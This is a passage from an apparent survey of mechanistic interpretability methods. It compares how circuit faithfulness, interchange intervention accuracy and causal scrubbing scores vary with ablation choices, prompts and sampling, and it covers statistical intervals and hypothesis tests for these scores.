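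"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tests models in which most weights are zero on 20 simple tasks. Each task requires choosing between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at or below 0.15, with every other node frozen at its average activation over the training data. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. The sparse circuit for the quotation-mark task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

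Mean ablation suits this purpose because it replaces each deleted node with a constant. The remaining nodes form a small network that runs on its own, and a person can draw every connection in it. Resampling would keep feeding in activations from the rest of the model. The average covers all the training data, not just prompts for the task, so the constants carry no information about which task the circuit is doing.

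The optimiser selected the circuits for low loss, so their low loss is not independent evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore also ablated only the circuit, leaving everything else intact, and performance fell severely. This check is the same measurement as the normalised completeness score, so it can still miss a backup that depends on part of the circuit.

Neither check tests what the nodes represent. For three tasks, the researchers spent about a day each interpreting the circuit by hand and checked their descriptions by patching activations. They call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and write that full confidence will ultimately require some variant of causal scrubbing. In the quotation-mark circuit, one node supposedly stores the type of quotation mark. Scrubbing would swap that node's activation between any two strings that open with the same type. If the node also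 carried something else that the model uses, the loss would rise. Mean ablation leaves this node untouched, so the ablation score would not change.

One of the hand-made explanations did pass a test of the kind Shlegeris proposed. The task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was inside another list. According to the explanation, the model detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. This predicts two ways to fool it:

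- An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close two lists when there is only one.
- A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one.

Both attacks worked on the complete sparse model, and the dilution attack also worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

These failures are stronger evidence for the rule than the circuit's loss, because the researchers predicted them from the explanation before observing them. They don't establish every detail of the rule, since other mechanisms that average over the text would fail in the same way. To get a simple bracket circuit, the researchers also removed some apparently redundant nodes by hand and rescaled others to compensate, a step they warn needs caution. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

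### Heads that suppress the right answer

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applies circuit scores to an ordinary and much larger model, Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. The prompt contains example sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. The paper measures the model's margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one.

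According to the paper, some heads store the class of each example at its label, and about 90 "reader" heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence. Other heads, called brakes, suppress whichever label came last, which the model would otherwise favour. Ablating 24 brakes together nearly triples the margin, so on average they also suppress the right answer, even though they correct a bias.

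The researchers tested two versions of the circuit. The smaller has 79 heads, and the larger adds 110 that matter when the labels are ordinary words. In both tests, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with those from another prompt that used the same pair of labels:

| Heads kept | Margin, symbol labels | Margin, rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
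| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The paper reports that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. Dividing the margins directly gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words. The normalised formula, which also subtracts the margin with no heads, gives 59% for symbols and 51% for rare words. Keeping random sets of about 79 heads did no better than keeping none, so the circuit clearly contains something important.

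The 189 heads have a normalised faithfulness of about 2.3 for both kinds of label. They outperform the full model because many of the heads outside the circuit lower the margin. The circuit includes the suppressing heads that the researchers identified, but ablating the remaining heads in the later layers removes further suppression.

This can also make a score deceptively good without raising it above 1. Suppose a model's helpful heads add 10 to the margin and its opposing heads subtract 4, leaving 6. A circuit with only three fifths of the helpful contribution and none of the opposing heads also has a margin of 6, so its faithfulness is 100%. The naive IOI circuit benefited in this way from leaving out the two heads that push against the right name. In the 79-head circuit, too, ablating the unnamed heads of the last eight layers raises the margin by 0.09 for symbols and 0.17 for rare words,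 which hides part of the damage done by ablating earlier layers.

Redwood Research had warned that a hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing by leaving out something that would hurt the scrubbed network's performance, and had proposed an adversary as a remedy. Here, the adversary would add the missing parts that lower the margin, and the margin would fall back towards the full model's.

The paper takes the high margin as evidence that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The margin does show that the 189 heads are enough to retrieve the right label, but they reproduce the model's behaviour poorly. On symbol labels, the 189-head circuit's margin differs from the model's by 0.89, while the margin with no heads differs by only 0.69 and the 79-head circuit's by 0.28. The original faithfulness score of Wang and colleagues uses this absolute difference, so it would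 rank the 189 heads below an empty circuit. Comparing the rare-word margins would give the same ranking. The choice of score should therefore depend on whether a researcher wants to find what drives the right answer or to reproduce the model's behaviour.

The researchers replaced heads only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The earlier positions, where the model stores the labels and their classes, ran normally, so the score tests only how the model reads the stored information. Separate experiments that change one sentence or exchange two labels support the account of how the model stores that information.

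The circuit also needed replacement values from closely matched prompts. With averages over ordinary text, a 67-head version did no better than random heads or no heads, and all three gave the wrong label a higher probability. Gao and colleagues' circuits work with averages over general training data, but the researchers chose the nodes by optimising under the same ablation.

Minimality remains largely untested. Ablating any single head in Qwen3-4B causes a loss of at most 0.14, and the researchers did not run Wang and colleagues' version of the test, which first removes other parts of the circuit. They argue that a short list of essential heads can't exist, because no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so it takes at least seven to produce a margin of 1.3. This explains why the model needs several heads, but not why it uses about 90 readers. When the researchers ablated 17 of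 the 20 strongest readers and amplified the other three, they recovered only part of the loss, so the ablated heads must carry information that the three lack.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, uses a common set of tasks and models to compare methods for finding explanations. It has one track for circuit localisation and one for causal variable localisation.

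For circuits, MIB measures normalised faithfulness at many circuit sizes, so that a method can't win by choosing one favourable size. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, the two main scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, as is a lower circuit–model distance (CMD). Leaving out components that hurt performance can improve a circuit's CPR but worsen its CMD. For example, a faithfulness of 2.3 adds 2.3 to the average for CPR, which improves that score, but adds 1.3 to the average distance for CMD, which worsens it. Reporting both scores distinguishes methods that find components that help performance from methods that find all components with a strong effect, whether they help or hurt.

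For causal variables, the researcher supplies the high-level model, and the method has to find the matching part of an activation vector. The main score is IIA. Methods can rotate the vector (as DAS does), select individual neurons, or use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

The best methods in the circuit track either estimated each component's effect from gradients, as EAP-IG does, or trained a mask over the components. In the variable track, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. DAS has an advantage because it trains on the outputs that the high-level model predicts, while sparse autoencoders learn their features without information about the variable the researcher is looking for. The ranking is useful to someone who already has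 a hypothesis, but it doesn't show how well either method would help someone form one.

The tracks share several tasks, including IOI, but their scores can't be compared directly. A CPR of 0.8 isn't equivalent to an IIA of 80%, because the two metrics measure different things. A circuit method ranks components without assigning variables to them, while a variable method locates one variable without identifying the rest of the circuit. It could therefore be easy to find a model's circuit but impossible to locate the proposed variable in it, or the reverse. To learn whether the tests give consistent results for a particular explanation, a researcher would have to specify both its components and its variables, and score it on both tests.

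## How circuit scores change with the ablation, the prompts and the run

The IOI circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, but that figure depends on both the circuit and the ablation. To separate their effects, researchers keep the circuit fixed, change one part of the measurement, and check whether the circuit still counts as faithful. They can also keep the task fixed, repeat the circuit search on other prompts, and compare the resulting circuits.

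*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) made the first systematic comparison of this kind for published circuits. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had earlier compared fewer options.

### Six choices in every ablation

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, the separate inputs of a head, neurons, or learned features |
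| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, mean, resampled, or random noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a run on the original input, or restore original activations in a run on a corrupted input |
| Set | The circuit or its complement |

They listed the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

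The last two choices interact. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher can run the model on the original sentence and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run it on a corrupted sentence and restore the circuit's original activations. Restoring is the more lenient test. Suppose node X is outside the circuit but reads from node A, which is inside it. Restoring A also gives X information about the original sentence, which X can pass on to the output. Corrupting everything outside the circuit overwrites X, so X can't pass that information on.

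### Published circuits scored again

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated edges and used the specified token positions, which is the combination closest to the original claim. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position rather than only the specified ones. Depending on the combination, the circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%.

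The score also depended on details that a reader would probably skip. Wang and colleagues calculated their means from about seven sentences per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller's group added more sentences. It was also higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first, and when the group averaged the percentages for each sentence instead of dividing one average by the other.

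Miller and colleagues found similar effects in two other circuits. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small model. Its discoverers had specified edges and token positions but tested neither. When Miller's team restricted the circuit to those positions, the scores were low, apparently because the model does some of the computation at other positions.

The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When every activation in the model was set to its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. When the activations were instead resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because they encoded the other sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling but did far better under mean ablation. Its discoverers wanted only to find where the recall happens, so the low score doesn't contradict their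 findings.

A mean over seven sentences is a poor estimate of a mean over many, and using more sentences fixes this. The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges should follow from the claim, so researchers who propose a set of edges should ablate edges. The replacement value is harder to choose, because changing it can change what the score measures.

Miller and colleagues show that the edges a circuit needs can depend on the ablation. They use Tracr models, which are tiny transformers compiled from known code. One of these models calculates, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. An edge from the input to an attention head carries only the position of each character. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which erases the positions, but not under resampling, which changes nothing because the positions are the same in every input.

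Conmy and colleagues treated the edges needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit and tested three search methods that rely on resampling against it. None recovered it fully. Miller's group tested edge-scoring versions of all three methods against the circuit needed under resampling, and each recovered it perfectly. The earlier failures came from defining the correct circuit with zero ablation when the methods used resampling.

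For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that mechanism for granted and only wants to explain which name is predicted. On this view, two very different scores can both be correct, but a faithfulness score for the IOI circuit means little unless the ablation is reported with it.

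### What later studies agree on

Some practices have since converged. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark provides common tasks and a common score. Several recent studies use EAP-IG or a variant of it to search for edges between attention heads and MLPs, and they pair each prompt with a corrupted one.

Studies still differ in other choices. Gao and colleagues replace the activations of deleted nodes with their means over general training data, while the study of in-context learning in Qwen3-4B resamples heads at the final position only. The animacy study accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness, but *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a study of how models predict gender, uses a threshold of 80%. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, most studies keep every output of a selected component, even if the search selected only some of its edges.

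### New samples and new wordings

Wu and colleagues kept the type of ablation fixed and varied the prompts. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each sample, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1.

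Earlier work had found that EAP-IG returns noticeably different circuits from such samples. Wu and colleagues trace part of the problem to how it scores an edge. Let $a^k$ be the edge's activation after $k$ of $K$ steps from the corrupted to the original input, and $g^k$ the gradient of the task metric there. EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP, calculate

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

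EAP-IG weights every step equally, while CEAP weights each step by how far the activation moved. Suppose one edge's activation moves by 0.9 in the first of two steps, changing the output by 0.9, and by 0.1 in the second, which leaves the output unchanged. Freezing this edge would change the output by 0.9, which is the score CEAP gives it, but EAP-IG gives it 0.5. A second edge with a steady effect of 0.6 gets 0.6 from both methods, so EAP-IG wrongly ranks it above the first. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks edges correctly and EAP-IG does not always do so.

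CEAP's circuits overlapped from one sample to the next at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they were not consistently more faithful. A more repeatable search therefore isn't necessarily more accurate.

Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. In one case, they used a circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, but with that circuit the wrong form got 0.22 more than the right one.

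They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can list all the ways to phrase the task. Weight-sparse training doesn't seem to help. In Gao and colleagues' models, circuits for different templates of the quotation-mark task had an average overlap of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary model closest to it in performance.

### Scores on a single input

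The same circuit can also score very differently on different prompts. For IOI under node ablation, Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They worry that a circuit can look faithful because very high and very low scores cancel out in the average.

Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation benign. They measure unfaithfulness, $U = |1 - \text{faithfulness}|$, so 0 is perfect. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but some larger circuits reached about 80.

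A small example shows how adding edges can worsen the score. Suppose four edges contribute 5, −4, 3 and −3 to the output, which makes a total of 1, and the search adds them in that order:

| Edges in the circuit | Circuit's output | Unfaithfulness | Pessimistic unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two-edge circuit gets a perfect score by coincidence. Wu and colleagues explain that a small circuit may compute a very different function from the network and still match its output on one input. A larger circuit may be closer to the network on most inputs but further away on that one. Scores over many prompts are less affected by such coincidences, and they fall more steadily as circuits grow.

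The last column is their remedy. If $U(m)$ is the unfaithfulness of the circuit with $m$ edges, and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the network, the pessimistic score is

$$\bar U(m) = \max_{m \le \hat m \le |E|} U(\hat m)$$

This score can never rise as the circuit grows. In practice, the maximum covers only the sizes tested. The score no longer describes one circuit, because a single bad circuit at a larger size worsens the score of every smaller one. It is better suited to comparing searches than to deciding whether a particular circuit is right.

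Like the ordinary ratio, this smoother score was worst on prompts where the model hardly showed the behaviour. Importance was spread more evenly over the edges on those prompts, so a circuit of a given size captured a smaller share of the total importance. The absolute gap between circuit and model was usually smaller there, so Wu and colleagues recommend dividing summed effects instead of averaging ratios.

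This explains the outliers well but doesn't answer Miller's concern, because errors in opposite directions also cancel in a sum. Reporting the absolute gap for each prompt would avoid both problems.

### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't show whether the network uses two mechanisms. *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which compared circuits from different search methods, argued that researchers should compare circuits by what they can do as well as by which edges they share. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies the same idea to circuits that a single method, ACDC, finds on different inputs.

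In the copying task, a prompt contains a run of unrelated words and later repeats the start of the run, and the model has to produce the word that came next. The researchers varied only how common the words are in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixture. With five Pythia models and three samples of prompts for each condition, this gave 75 circuits.

They then looked at the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits. If these edges did something special for, say, rare words, adding them to the edges common to all five conditions should help mainly with rare words:

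| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gained on own band | Accuracy gained on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much on the other word-frequency bands as on their own. Two samples from the same band gave circuits that differed nearly as much as circuits from different bands, so most of the difference between circuits was unrelated to word frequency. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three samples from a band, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples' test prompts as on its own.

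Such a result could also mean that the method can't detect different mechanisms. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

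The researchers have weaker evidence that resampling causes the small remaining advantage for each circuit's own band. Their reason is that the advantage vanishes under zero ablation, but in the three largest models, zero ablation left almost no accuracy to gain on any band, so an advantage could hardly have appeared. Under mean ablation, the average advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 under resampling, though not statistically significant.

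These findings make it less certain that models use redundant algorithms for different templates, as Wu and colleagues conclude. Their main evidence is low overlap between circuits, but the copying circuits show that low overlap can arise without a difference in mechanism. Still, an overlap near zero is far lower than any in the table, and the borrowed circuit that favoured the wrong verb did fail to transfer. Testing circuits systematically across the two groups of templates would be more convincing than either result.

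### Random circuits as a baseline

Each of the 75 circuits beat 100 random edge sets of the same size, but this was an easy test because the random sets didn't have to be connected. Copying typically needs a three-edge path from the input to one head, then to a second head, then to the output. In the largest model, the circuit used to set the search threshold contained 2.6% of the edges. A random set of that size contains all three edges of any particular path with a probability of about 0.026³, or 1 in 57,000.

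A circuit found from another sample of prompts is a more demanding comparison, and here it does equally well. The discovered circuits are therefore much better than chance, but other circuits can be just as good. Exhaustive searches had already found this in very small networks, and these results extend the finding to language models.

Scores also depend on the test's level of detail, but a more detailed test doesn't always give lower scores. When the researchers kept only the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When they kept every output of the components those edges start from, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. For IOI, Miller and colleagues found the opposite, with higher scores when they kept only the circuit's edges. This may be because some of the extra IOI edges reduce the model's preference for the right name.

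### Circuits that work on another task

A circuit can also score well on a task it wasn't found on. Veloso and Schütze searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits behind several kinds of gender prediction. The circuit for inferring gender from a stereotype, as in "The nurse identifies as", had a faithfulness of 1.0 on prompts that state the gender with a pronoun, as in "She identifies as". Their procedure requires a faithfulness of only 0.8 from a task's own circuit, so a circuit found on another task can score higher.

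Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypes and factual knowledge of gender are severely entangled in the model. The transfer suggests that removing one circuit would damage the other ability. However, circuits for predicting gender words transferred widely, averaging 77% on tasks of that type and 73% on pronoun prediction. Testing a circuit from a task unrelated to gender would show how much of the transfer comes from components that many tasks need.

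### Which problems affect IIA and causal scrubbing

Several of these instabilities come from ablating everything outside the circuit. An interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so there is no choice between zero and mean ablation, and removing opposing components can't inflate the score. Causal scrubbing does replace activations outside the circuit, but always with activations from other inputs.

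| Source of variation | IIA | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Set by the source input | Always resampled, but the grouping of draws can vary |
| Level of detail | Choice of layer, position and block size | Choice of graph |
| Small denominators | None | Only if the intact and shuffled losses are close |
| Choice of prompts | Affects the score | Affects the score |
| Repeated runs | DAS may learn a different rotation | Random draws add noise, but there is no search |

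Most of these entries follow from how the tests work, not from experiments that vary one choice at a time. Miller and colleagues left out scrubbing-style tests because they take too much compute, and neither Wu and colleagues nor *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* covers them. The parenthesis explanation's score rose by up to seven points when the algorithm drew more inputs separately, which hints at the size of the effect.

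*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured IIA by replacing the whole residual stream at the final position with its value on a prompt from the same word-frequency band or a different one. In models above 70M parameters, IIA was at least 0.94 at the best layer, and using a different band changed it by at most 0.004. However, the best layer was always late in the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. Swapping it would then transfer the answer whichever mechanism had produced it. In layers 0 to 2, the same swap never transferred the answer, so the choice of layer alone can move IIA from 0 to nearly 1.

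## Statistical tests and formal guarantees for the scores

Even after a researcher has chosen the layer, the ablation, the prompts and the formula, the score is still an average over a sample of inputs and interventions, and another sample would give a somewhat different average. The average also doesn't show whether the failures all involve a few unusual inputs or whether every input fails occasionally.

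### How precise a typical IIA is

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 pairs of base and source independently, and the network matches the high-level model on 900 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for averages of any quantity between 0 and 1, limits how far this 90% can be from the true IIA. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error after $n$ pairs is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

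For 1,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin of error is 0.043, so if the observed IIA is 90%, the true IIA lies between 85.7% and 94.3% with 95% confidence. Since each pair either matches or doesn't, the exact binomial distribution also applies, and it gives a narrower interval of about 88% to 92%. Two alignments that score 89% and 91% on separate samples of this size could easily be equally good. Even 1,000 matches out of 1,000 are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

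The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the researcher forms 1,000 pairs from only 40 sentences, each sentence appears about 50 times. A few unusual sentences can then shift the score, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Intervals that stay valid while the test runs

The interval also assumes that the researcher chose the number of pairs in advance. In practice, researchers watch the score as it comes in, stop when they like it, and take more samples where they suspect failures. Each extra look gives them another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that allow for both this kind of stopping and this kind of sampling.

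The researcher first has to state which average the score estimates:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1 for one input and one intervention. For IIA, $Y$ is 1 when the two models disagree, so IIA is $1 - \theta$. When a researcher restores part of a circuit in a corrupted run, $Y$ is the share of the lost performance that is recovered. Causal scrubbing fits this setup less well, because a loss has no upper limit and loss recovered is a ratio of differences between averages. A researcher could cap the loss on each run, but would then be estimating a different quantity.

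To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all possible sample sizes. Size $n$ gets $\delta_n = 6\delta / (\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the intervals at every sample size contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any point for any reason. However, the intervals are wider. After 1,000 pairs the half-width is 0.095 instead of 0.043, so with a measured IIA of 90%, the true average could be anywhere from 80.5% to 99.5%.

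A second construction usually gives a much narrower interval. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the scores will differ from $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The 95% interval contains every value of $m$ against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, the gambler quickly reaches 20 dollars against wrong values, so the interval shrinks quickly.

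Sampling more often where failures seem likely would normally bias the score. Suppose 10% of swaps under $\Pi$ involve a negation, half of those fail, and all other swaps succeed, so the true failure rate is 5%. A researcher who notices the pattern draws 30% of the sample from swaps with a negation and the other 70% from $\Pi$. Then 37% of the sampled swaps involve a negation, and 18.5% of the sample fails. Asiaee corrects this by multiplying each result by the swap's probability under $\Pi$ and dividing by its probability under the sampling plan. A swap with a negation gets a weight of 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, which brings the failure rate back to 5%. The plan may depend on all earlier results, but not on the result of the current swap. Because 70% of the sampling always follows $\Pi$, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, so a single rare swap can't dominate the estimate.

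Asiaee tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The high-level models were compressed versions of it that keep 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each intervention swapped every retained neuron with probability $p$. The results for 256 neurons were:

| How the network was compressed | IIA, $p$ = 0.1 | Swaps to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Swaps to certify 90%, betting | IIA, $p$ = 0.5 |
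|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the neurons that vary most | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merging neurons | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Keeping random neurons | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 | 0.521 |

Certifying 90% means testing swaps until the whole interval lies above 90%. The estimates for $p = 0.5$ come from 5,000 swaps and have a half-width of 0.046, so none of these models could be certified at that value. Changing $p$ lowers IIA by 30 to 43 points, far more than the sampling error, and the statistics give no basis for choosing $p$.

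Adaptive sampling did not clearly help. Certifying that one borderline model was above 90% took a median of 1,217 swaps over five runs with ordinary sampling, and 1,708 and 3,800 with two adaptive plans. Showing that a poor model was below 70% took a median of 88 swaps with ordinary sampling, and 118 and 201 with the adaptive plans. The better adaptive plan beat ordinary sampling in three of the five runs on the poor model, so it may help find failures, but five runs are too few to tell.

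In GPT-2 small, Asiaee measured how much of the IOI logit difference returns when the heads in a circuit get their original activations back during a corrupted run. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. After 2,000 samples, the half-width of the confidence interval was 0.070 with Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.005 with a betting-based method. Certifying a recovery of 95% took 357 samples for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit.

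These numbers are precise, but the score is lenient. The three heads are Name Movers, whose original activations already reflect what earlier heads computed, so restoring them doesn't show that three heads can do the task alone. The method also clips each recovery to between 0 and 1, so a circuit with twice the model's logit difference would get a perfect score.

### Null hypotheses for circuits

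An interval doesn't say how high a score should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, compare circuits with an ideal, and also with random circuits. They formulate five null hypotheses:

| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of inputs | The circuit and the model perform differently |
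| Independence | With the circuit ablated, performance on an input is unrelated to the full model's performance on it | The rest of the model still has information about the task |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge does more damage than removing an irrelevant edge in over 90% of comparisons | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | The circuit is unusually faithful |
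| Partial necessity | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit in at most 90% of comparisons | The circuit is unusually important |

Nobody knows beforehand which edges are irrelevant, so for the minimality test Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume it does nothing, and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges. They also divide the significance level by the number of edges tested.

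"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" applied its tests to two circuits in Tracr models, whose mechanisms are known, and to four circuits that researchers had found by hand. Those four were the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit for completing Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit, which continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

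| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

All four hand-found circuits did better on the comparisons with random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 5%, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. These random circuits are a harder comparison than the random edge sets in the copying study, because Shi and colleagues built them from complete paths between input and output. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating an equally large random circuit from its complement. The documentation circuit no longer passed this test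 when the random circuits could include any part of the model.

A pass on one of the first three tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. If a researcher uses too few inputs, the test will fail to reject that hypothesis even when the circuit is flawed, and the circuit will pass. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect.

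The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of the differences. A circuit that performs very slightly worse than the model on every input fails, while one that is far too confident on half the inputs and not nearly confident enough on the other half passes, even though it reproduces the model much less accurately. The failures in the table are therefore hard to interpret without the faithfulness scores.

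The minimality failures are more useful because they show which edges a researcher can remove. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

### Two meanings of the same average

Suppose a high-level model describes 90% of inputs perfectly, and every swap that involves one of the remaining inputs fails. If the researcher draws base and source independently, the probability that both come from the 90% is 0.9 × 0.9, so IIA is 81%. Now suppose every input fails with 19% of its partners, and these failures are scattered at random. IIA is 81% again, but the explanation cannot be trusted on any large group of inputs. Among 1,000 inputs, the largest group without a failed swap would contain about 40, compared with 900 in the first case.

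Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, distinguish these cases with a graph whose nodes are inputs. They connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable in the high-level model. If every input in a group is connected to every other, the abstraction holds exactly on that group, at least for single-variable swaps. Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, and one failed swap is enough to break up a group, so they use a greedy search and accept groups with 98% of the possible connections.

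The first example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute ($o_1$ AND $o_2$) OR $o_3$, where each of the three is true half the time. The initial high-level model had one variable, the final answer. At one position in layer 7, its IIA was about 0.78. The search divided the inputs into a group where $o_1$ AND $o_2$ is false and a group where it is true. In the first group the answer is $o_3$, which suggests that this position stores $o_3$ and not the answer.

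If the position stores only $o_3$, a swap goes wrong when the source's $o_3$ is false and the two inputs differ on $o_1$ AND $o_2$. This happens with probability 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%, so the IIA would be 81%, which is close to the measured score. Li and colleagues then made $o_1$ AND $o_2$ a separate variable and repeated the analysis, which led them to the formula's full structure.

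In the second example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. The proposed variable is the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, but the explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier using the model's internal features could select new inputs on which IIA was 98%. A researcher could therefore state in advance which inputs the explanation applies to.

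A high IIA within a group can also be trivial. The third example tests the part of Llama 3.1 8B that supposedly stores which language people speak in a city. Its overall IIA was only 14.3%, but IIA was about 98% within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within a group of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a part with no effect on the output would score just as well. In the logic example, every answer in the second group is "true", so swaps within that group cannot reveal an error. The group of statement positions is better evidence because it contains several positions, and the predicted answer depends on which one is swapped in.

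### Combining several high-level models

A researcher can use different explanations for different inputs instead of restricting one explanation to some inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately in the early layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers and several other quantities had intermediate IIA, which suggests that the network has progressed further on some inputs than on others.

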